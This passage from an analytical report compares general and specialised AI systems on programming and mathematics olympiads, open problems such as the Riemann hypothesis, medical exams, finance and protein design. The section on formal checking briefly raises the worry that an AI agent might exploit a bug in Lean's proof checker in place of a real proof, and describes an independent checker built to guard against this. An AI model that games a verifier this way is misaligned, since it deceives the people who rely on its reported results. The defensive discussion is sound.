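Google is the most open to tuning of the three leading developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The entries for its stronger Gemini 4 models, released the same month, list many features but not tuning. Anthropic's models are the hardest to tune. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024.

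Companies that specialise the newest closed models therefore have to rely mainly on prompts and a harness. To change the weights, they have to start from an older or smaller commercial model, or from an open-weight one. This puts tuned systems at a disadvantage in comparisons with the latest general models, even if tuning works well. Open-weight models at least avoid forced retirement, because a company that has downloaded the weights can run its tuned version for as long as it likes.

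## General and specialised systems in programming and mathematics contests

Contests allow unusually direct comparisons between general and specialised systems because the problems are new each year, the rules are strict, and the scores of human contestants show how hard the problems were. In programming, OpenAI built a specialised contest system from one general model and then compared it with its next general model.

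### OpenAI's contest system and the general model that followed

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants have two five-hour sessions to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with their own points, so a program that is correct but too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

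Specialised systems for such contests have usually written many programs and then tried to choose well among them. DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, generated up to a million programs for a problem and picked ten to submit. For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI applied this approach to o1, its first general reasoning model. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe the resulting system, o1-ioi. The team first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then built a harness that handled each subtask separately:

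1. The model writes 10,000 programs for the subtask.
2. It also writes code that generates random test inputs, and more code that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The harness keeps inputs that at least 75 percent of the checkers accept, until it has 256.
3. The harness runs every program on these inputs and groups together programs that give identical outputs.
4. It scores each program on a learned estimate of quality, errors on the generated inputs, and failures on the test cases published with the problem. A group's score is the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
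5. It submits the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, up to the limit of 50.

The grouping keeps the system from wasting submissions on programs that behave identically. The team chose the penalties by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads, so the harness was specialised for one contest and its rules.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When the team later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written many good programs that the hand-built selection procedure missed. Submitting everything would have scored 206 points more than choosing at random, and the selection procedure gained 57 of those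 points, or 28 percent.

OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions for each. The ranking was the same on CodeForces, a website that runs live contests and rates competitors.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the published tests | 2092 | 96 |
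| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. The filter, a simple rule, accounts for 285 of these, more than half of the gain. The extra coding training accounts for 134 and the rest of the procedure for 122. The later model was rated 510 points above the complete system. CodeForces uses a version of the Elo formula from chess, under which a competitor with a 510-point lead should place higher in about 95 percent of contests.

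Part of the explanation is that o3 checks its own work. A fast program for a hard problem is difficult to write correctly, but a slow one that tries every possibility is usually simple. On problems where checking is difficult, o3 often writes both, runs them on small inputs and compares the answers. In one case it generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on each and looked for mismatches. The o1-ioi harness had used generated test inputs for a similar purpose. o3's procedure emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone writing it, presumably because attempts that included a check were more often correct.

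The comparison has a serious confound, because o3 had also received more reinforcement learning than o1. The version that attempted the olympiad problems was even later than the one in the table and had more recent training data, but that data ended before the contest, and a search found none of the problems in it. Some selection also took place outside the model. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and the team submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation.

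The result is good evidence that a newer general model can outperform a specialised system built on an older one, as the argument from scale predicts. It is much weaker evidence about whether specialising o3 would have helped. To test that, OpenAI would have had to give o3 the same coding training and harness and compare it with the unmodified model.

The harness was also hard to reuse because it needed published test cases and a scoring system that allows repeated submissions, and ordinary software projects often have neither. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, o3's success rate was 22.8 percentage points above o1's without any specialised selection procedure. El-Kishky and colleagues take this as evidence that better reasoning carries over to practical work. That is plausible, but o3 may also have been trained on similar tasks.

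### What tuning added to NVIDIA's models

In September 2026, NVIDIA researchers published *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues), which tests two of the company's general models before and after tuning. Both models are mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

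The team collected 22,000 contest problems from the previous two decades and removed any that appeared in the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another developer's general model, wrote worked solutions. The team trained Nano for three passes over 1.2 million of these solutions, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on 2,847 problems. Ultra received one pass over about 478,000 solutions and no further reinforcement learning, partly because of the cost. The table gives average single-attempt scores as percentages. ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult contest problems.

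| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before tuning | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano after tuning | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra before tuning | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra after tuning | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Training on worked solutions raised Nano's score on the 2025 informatics olympiad from 130 to 280 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. This put Nano slightly ahead of the untuned Ultra, which has 18 times as many active parameters. Such a gain makes tuning worthwhile for a developer who needs a small model for one known task.

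But most of that gain came from imitating a general model. When the team applied reinforcement learning to the original Nano without the worked solutions, its olympiad score rose only from 21.7 to 24.9 percent. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still beat both tuned models on the two contests, though they did better than it on LiveCodeBench Pro. GLM 5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai that NVIDIA had not tuned, beat both tuned models on all three tests.

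Tuning raised Ultra's olympiad score by only 5.2 percentage points, compared with 26.8 for Nano. Ficek and colleagues attribute this to Ultra's stronger starting point. They are probably partly right, but Ultra was also trained on less than a seventh as many examples as Nano, counting repeats, and the choice of teacher mattered a great deal. When the team trained Ultra on solutions written by GLM 5.2 instead, its score rose by 13.9 points to 59.4 percent, still below GLM 5.2's own 66.0 percent. This suggests that a strong general model can still benefit from specialisation if it has a better model to learn from.

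The harness added more than the last stages of training did. NVIDIA's procedure, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the harness submits ten that differ from one another. To choose them, it first picks ten programs by repeatedly adding the one least like any already picked. It then groups the remaining programs around these ten and takes the most promising program from each group. The next round's prompt includes three earlier programs and the best score so far on each subtask, so the model can work on the subtasks it has not solved.

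With this procedure, Nano rose from 360.6 points after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth, above the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3. Ultra, the larger model, rose from 343.9 to 502.0. Ultra gained much more from feedback, and a comparison of single attempts, where the two were only about 13 points apart, would have missed most of its advantage.

### The live run at the 2026 informatics olympiad

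NVIDIA then built a system specifically for the 2026 contest. It used the version of Ultra trained on GLM 5.2's solutions, with the weights stored at lower numerical precision. This lowered the single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points but let the model generate text 3.7 times as fast, which the team judged worthwhile under a time limit. For the final round, the team raised the number of programs per problem from 200 to 1,000 and chose among them by running them on test inputs the model had generated, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi.

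The system scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human contestant's score of 498.27. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that beat the top contestant on an olympiad problem set.

They ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, and kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. But the run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once, so the researchers describe the run as a comparison under equal rules but not equal resources.

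The special measures for the final round may have contributed little. After the contest, the team ran the ordinary five-round procedure on the same problems five times. The runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live result was within the normal spread. The lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind the best human.

This is the strongest result for a specialised system in programming, but it does not show that the tuning was necessary. The published comparison for 2026 is with human contestants, and GenCorrect does not require a particular model. GLM 5.2 outperformed the tuned Ultra on single attempts at the 2025 problems, and it might have scored at least as well in GenCorrect. But the tuned model might have been better at revising its programs, because its training included examples of improving an earlier solution. Running both models in GenCorrect would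 settle the question. The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

### The mathematics olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have nine hours in total and must write full proofs, so guessing a final answer earns few points.

In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the problems with two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its language model, trained on artificial geometry problems, suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a hand-designed program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof handled the other problems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A neural network suggested steps, a search procedure related to the one in AlphaZero explored them, and Lean rejected any that were invalid.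 Because the result of Lean's check could serve as the reward, AlphaProof could train on millions of problems without written solutions.

Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved that year's hardest problem, which only five human contestants managed, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaProof also relied on test-time training, in which it created variations of a contest problem and practised on them until it found a proof. This took up to three days for some problems.

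A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points, which met the gold-medal standard. Both read the problems in ordinary English and wrote proofs in prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its system as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model and had three former medallists grade its answers. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini called Deep Think, and Olympiad officials graded its answers.

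Google gave its model a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching olympiad questions, and had also trained it on theorem-proving data. This specialised help is closer to Medprompt than to a separately built prover, but it means that Google's score alone does not show what an unassisted general model could do.

The switch from specialised to general models does not account for all of the increase from 28 to 35 points, because AI of every kind had improved in the meantime. Harmonic's Aristotle, a specialised system that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems, so the specialised route had kept pace in the number of problems solved. The general models' clearer advantage was that they did not need people to translate the problems and could finish in the time allowed to students.

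According to press reports, three general models achieved perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. These reports are weaker evidence than a developer's technical account or an official grading, because a score alone doesn't show how many attempts a model had or what material its developer supplied. If the scores are right, the olympiad is also no longer useful for comparing general and specialised systems, since a specialised system could not score higher than 42 out of 42.

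### Open problems solved in 2026

Contest problems resemble thousands of earlier ones in the training data. An open research problem is a better test of whether ability carries over to unfamiliar problems, because nobody has published a solution for the model to learn from. General models solved several famous open problems in 2026, with very different amounts of computation and human help.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that Anthropic had released this model to the public a few weeks earlier. The discovery therefore did not depend on a private mathematical version of Claude. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested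 the problem to Alpöge. Several independent mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

The next month Anthropic described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how prime numbers are distributed are on a particular vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them are. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent but did not prove the hypothesis.

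The harness was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Its first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the main ideas and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude reached the result by combining a recent series of papers on zeta zeros with a 2000 paper by the mathematician Enrico Bombieri. Broad reading evidently helped, though all of it was within one area of mathematics.

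A much larger effort tackled the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September OpenAI proved that it can. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest under a smooth external force and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks.

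OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an unreleased internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", the company's strongest announced model at the time. Many copies of the model worked as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The company first assigned them all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

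Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to share each group's best insights with the others. During the run, they replaced the model with a further trained version. The successful group involved about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the start.

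The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude had used for its bound on the zeta zeros. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output for all the attempted problems, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share is $6.5 million. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence of what a general model can do with a very large budget for one answer, and a single attempt by the same model would probably have failed.

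In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge claims credit for the starting point, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and find the right place to apply them. Alpöge adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was to chain together a standard construction in number theory, the theta lift, about √X times for a sum over primes of length X. Alpöge expected that number alone to astonish other mathematicians.

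This work depended more on expert guidance than the others did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes. Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. One of the OpenAI results is also the first entry in Alpöge's timeline of the proof, which ends about six weeks later.

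### What formal checking contributed

In AlphaProof, Lean was part of the search, because the system was limited to proposing steps that Lean could process. In at least two of the 2026 results, Lean was used only once the argument had been found. After OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Anthropic's staff checked the bound on the zeta zeros while Claude and another employee prepared the Lean version. Unlike the specialised systems of 2024, these models could search for proofs without a formal checker.

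Lean was far more important for the Riemann hypothesis, where the published proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any group of referees to read in a reasonable time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge released no paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

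Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people repeated this step and got the same exported proof.
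3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs by different developers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The fourth check addresses some people's worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean's own checker instead of proving the theorem. This became more pressing in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in that checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's code.

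Specialised tools remained essential in mathematics, but their role changed. Lean, its checkers and Mathlib are software and knowledge that people built for this one domain, and they let mathematicians trust proofs too long for anyone to read. They didn't have to be better than a general model at finding proofs.

### How general the successful systems were

The developers do not mention a separate model trained only for mathematics in their accounts of these proofs. Their harnesses were not specific to one problem either, since Claude Code is a programming tool and OpenAI used the same system of agents on every problem it attempted. General models succeeded on these open problems, where the specialised route has no comparable result.

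As with Olmo 3, though, one can infer little about these models' training data from the label "general", and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the mixtures they used. Intensive practice in mathematics may have mattered more than breadth. One reason to expect breadth to matter, at least within mathematics, is that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Kakaes's report.

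Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This is a reasonable inference from success in both programming and mathematics, but developers already had automatic checks and many training problems in both subjects. The proofs provide little evidence about reasoning in fields where answers are hard to verify.

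The Navier–Stokes problem may also not have been entirely new to OpenAI's model. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours connected with their work. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Direct copying looks unlikely, because the two proofs differ considerably and the groups proved different results for fluids without viscosity. Williams reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

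Famous successes also don't show how often a system fails. OpenAI's agents worked on all the open Millennium problems before most of the agents moved to Navier–Stokes, which had looked most promising after a few days and was the only one OpenAI announced as solved. Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed at its actual goal. Contests are better for measuring reliability because the list of problems is fixed and every failure is counted, even though the problems are more familiar.

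## Medicine, finance, biology and chess

Contest problems suit general models because they consist of words and symbols, thousands of earlier ones are public, and software or a strict marking scheme can grade the answers. Much professional work lacks at least one of these features. Hospital records are private, X-rays and proteins are not text, and two good doctors may disagree about the right advice. It is easy to check who won a chess game, but a chess position is not language.

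A common view is that specialised systems survive longest where the data are not language and a fast, exact simulator can supply unlimited practice. These four fields allow a rough test of that view.

### Medical exams

In 2023 the leading specialised model in medicine was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could beat it without any tuning. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine sets of exam questions. The team, nearly all from Microsoft, then developed Medprompt, the harness mentioned earlier, which works in four steps:

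1. GPT-4 writes out reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. The software discards the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, because their reasoning is probably unsound.
2. A small model converts each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.
3. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers.
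4. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

The table shows accuracy as a percentage on four of the nine sets.

| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
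| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| College medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

With Medprompt, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine benchmarks and tied on the ninth. Its lead on PubMedQA was one question out of 500, but on MedQA it made 27 percent fewer errors. The written reasoning contributed most, adding 3.4 points on MedQA, while the similar examples and the shuffled options added about 2.2 each. GPT-4 also scored higher with examples of its own reasoning (86.9 percent) than with examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8 percent).

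Despite its name, Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's score by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt on eight other sets of questions, from subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, which is about the same as the 7.1 points it added in medicine.

The result is weaker evidence against specialised training than it first appears. Medprompt draws on solved medical questions from each test's training set, so GPT-4 also had specialised help, in its prompt rather than its weights. The experiment shows that a strong general model with medical examples can beat a tuned model built on a different base, but nobody tuned GPT-4 to see whether that would do better still. Nori and colleagues expected that tuning and prompting might work well together.

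Medprompt's own advantage did not last long. In 2024, the follow-up study *From Medprompt to o1* found that OpenAI's o1-preview did better with a plain prompt than GPT-4 had with the full Medprompt procedure, and that adding solved examples tended to make o1-preview worse.

### What medical training adds

Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a cleaner way to measure the value of medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Developers had built these models by further training general ones, such as Llama, on medical text, mostly public research articles and exam questions.

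Earlier papers often reported that medical models outperformed their base models, but many used one prompt for both or didn't check whether the difference could be chance. Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and examples, and counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant. The table shows how often the medical model beat its base model.

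| Type of question | Examples in prompt | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Some of the losses occurred because models failed to answer in the required form. When software forced every model to choose an answer letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8 to 14.6 percent, and the win rate rose to 16.9 percent. Most comparisons were then ties, so the medical training seems to have neither helped nor hurt much. Tuning both kinds of model on each task left the medical ones with an average lead of only 1.6 percent on knowledge questions and no consistent lead on clinical notes.

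Two medical models did much better than the rest. Without examples in the prompt, one beat its base model on 75 percent of the clinical-note tests and the other on 87.5 percent, and neither lost on any. Both were built from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their medical training data included conversations. Part of their improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer requests in general.

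The most likely reason for the small effect is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same public literature, a possibility that Jeong and colleagues raise. This would also explain why Lang1, which was pretrained on private hospital notes, did so much better against general models than these ten did. The study's models are now old, and its results provide little evidence about medical training on data that general developers lack.

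More recent studies usually compare medical models with unrelated general ones. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Google's MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that medical tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

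### Medical images

General models have been trained less on scans than on medical text, so specialised training might help more with scans. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) tested 18 models on X-rays, eye scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. Some models diagnosed disease from images, and others answered questions about them.

For diagnosis, the researchers measured the probability that a model gives a diseased image a higher risk score than a healthy one (guessing scores 50 percent). For questions, they measured accuracy. They tuned models lightly, either by training a small classifier on top of a frozen model or by using adapters. The table gives the average lead in percentage points.

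| Setting | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind tuned | Specialists by 4 (could be chance) | Specialists by 7 |
| Tuned general models against untuned specialists | General models by 18 | General models by 9 |
| Both tuned, on scans unfamiliar to the specialists | General models by 5 (could be chance) | General models by 6 |

In the fourth setting, several copies of a model discussed each image before answering. This brought small, inconsistent gains, with no significant difference between general and specialised models.

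Tuning could greatly improve the general models' results. On a large set of chest X-rays, they averaged 50.4 percent before tuning, no better than guessing, and 84.5 percent afterwards. That set had more than 220,000 training images, but on a set of eye photographs with only 364, the tuned models reached 77.9 percent, compared with 75.9 for the best untuned specialist. The eye test set had only 56 images, so this small lead is weak evidence that they were better.

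The second row of the table shows what a hospital can achieve by tuning a general model on some labelled scans. The comparison is uneven because the specialist model was not tuned on those scans. The four settings do not include a tuned specialist working on a familiar type of scan, which might well have been the strongest option. The third row is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that medical training did not make models better at learning new kinds of medical image.

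Specialised training can still be worthwhile when the model has to be small. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did better on medical images than much larger general models and lost only a little of its general ability.

### Clinical work in 2026

Results from 2026 conflict on whether general or specialised models are best for clinical work. *LiveMedBench* (February 2026) compared 38 models using physicians' grading criteria. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent and clearly beat the best specialised model, from the Chinese Baichuan series. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored only 5.9 percent, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4 percent.

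In November, the order was reversed on another test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general and two medical systems on 1,536 items written by physicians in Chinese. Some were multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. Others described a patient and asked a specific question. The hardest supplied a complete laboratory report, and the model had to work out what was wrong. A response earned points for each criterion it met, but scored zero if it contained a dangerous error.

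Every system answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly, so exams of this kind no longer separate the leading models. The other items still separated them. The two medical systems scored highest overall, Baichuan-M4 with 56.3 percent of the available points and OpenEvidence with 44.9 percent. Kimi K3, the best general model, scored 44.6 percent. OpenEvidence ranked only seventh on the patient descriptions but first on the laboratory reports.

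On those reports, the ten systems earned on average 77 percent of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 16 percent for recommending what to do. Baichuan-M4 did worst on recommendations and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how the physicians weighted the parts of an answer. Zhao and colleagues caution that they used OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the other systems, and that two medical systems are too few to support a conclusion about medical systems in general.

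Disagreement among graders adds to the uncertainty. Physicians in the same study often disagreed about whether a response had applied the evidence correctly. In the survey where American doctors preferred OpenEvidence, Feng and colleagues found only modest agreement between doctors who compared the same two answers. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result.

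AI graders did not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini to judge the same pairs of answers. The models usually agreed with the doctors on the best system but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 also strongly favoured its own answers, and this bias would matter too if GPT-5.5 were the grader in reinforcement learning.

Specialised models have a firmer advantage on narrow hospital tasks with local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes sorting patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, tuned on that hospital's requests, beat two untuned models about 70 times larger, one general and one medical. The larger models had far more medical knowledge, but the task depended on the hospital's administrative rules. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because only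 the small model had seen examples from the hospital. A few dozen examples in the larger models' prompts might have closed much of the gap.

### Finance

In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, one of the most ambitious attempts at a specialised language model. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that was about half financial and half general. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4 on the same public tasks. Both models worked from prompts, without tuning for each task. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed items and false alarms.

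| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 |
| Judging sentiment in financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 |
| Answering a series of questions that need calculations from company reports | 43 | 76 |

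GPT-4's largest leads were in the first and last rows. The last task requires arithmetic and following a conversation, so general reasoning probably mattered more than financial knowledge. BloombergGPT kept a small lead over GPT-4 at finding names. Small models tuned on labelled examples still did best on that task and on the gold headlines, which both have fixed categories. They scored about 83 on names and 95 on headlines.

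The comparison with GPT-4 does not show that financial data had no value, because by outside estimates OpenAI used nearly a hundred times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT's data was also less exclusive than its origin suggests, since most of the financial text came from web pages and less than 1 percent of the whole mixture was Bloomberg's own writing. On Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62, while the best of three older general models averaged 36. Li and colleagues could not run GPT-4 on those private tests, where a specialised model had the best chance of staying ahead.

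Most later financial models started from a general model. For *Fin-R1* (2025), a team led from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 60,000 reasoning examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning. It averaged 75.2 on five financial tests, compared with 78.2 for DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly 100 times its size, but beat DeepSeek-R1 on two tests that require calculations from company reports. Specialised training remained useful in finance as a way to give a small model most of a large model's ability.

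### Protein structure and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 specifically to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. In a 2020 competition on unpublished structures, its typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. General language models of the time could not do anything comparable.

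Designing a new protein reverses the problem. A common aim is a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a virus or a receptor on a cell. Researchers usually combine several specialised models. RFdiffusion starts from random positions and gradually refines them into a plausible backbone that fits the target. ProteinMPNN then proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold predicts the shape of each sequence, and the researchers make only the most promising ones in the laboratory. In the 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, Watson, Juergens and colleagues reported that, across five targets, 19 percent of their designs bound to the intended target.

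General models entered this field in November 2026, when OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report by Nature's news team.

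The figures of 11 and 19 percent don't show which route is better, because some targets are much easier than others and laboratories set different thresholds for binding. BindCraft, a later specialised system, had success rates between 10 and 100 percent depending on the target. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same targets, number of designs and laboratory test.

OpenAI's result also relied partly on specialised models, which helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. It is good evidence that a general model can do part of a task previously done by purpose-built systems, but it does not show that a general model can replace them. Running the same specialised models on simple backbones, without GPT-6.2's designs, would show how much the general model contributed.

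Biologists have no fast and exact way to check a design by computer. AlphaFold's predictions come from a trained network and can be wrong, while laboratory tests take days or weeks. This limits how much both general and specialised models can learn from their own attempts.

### Chess

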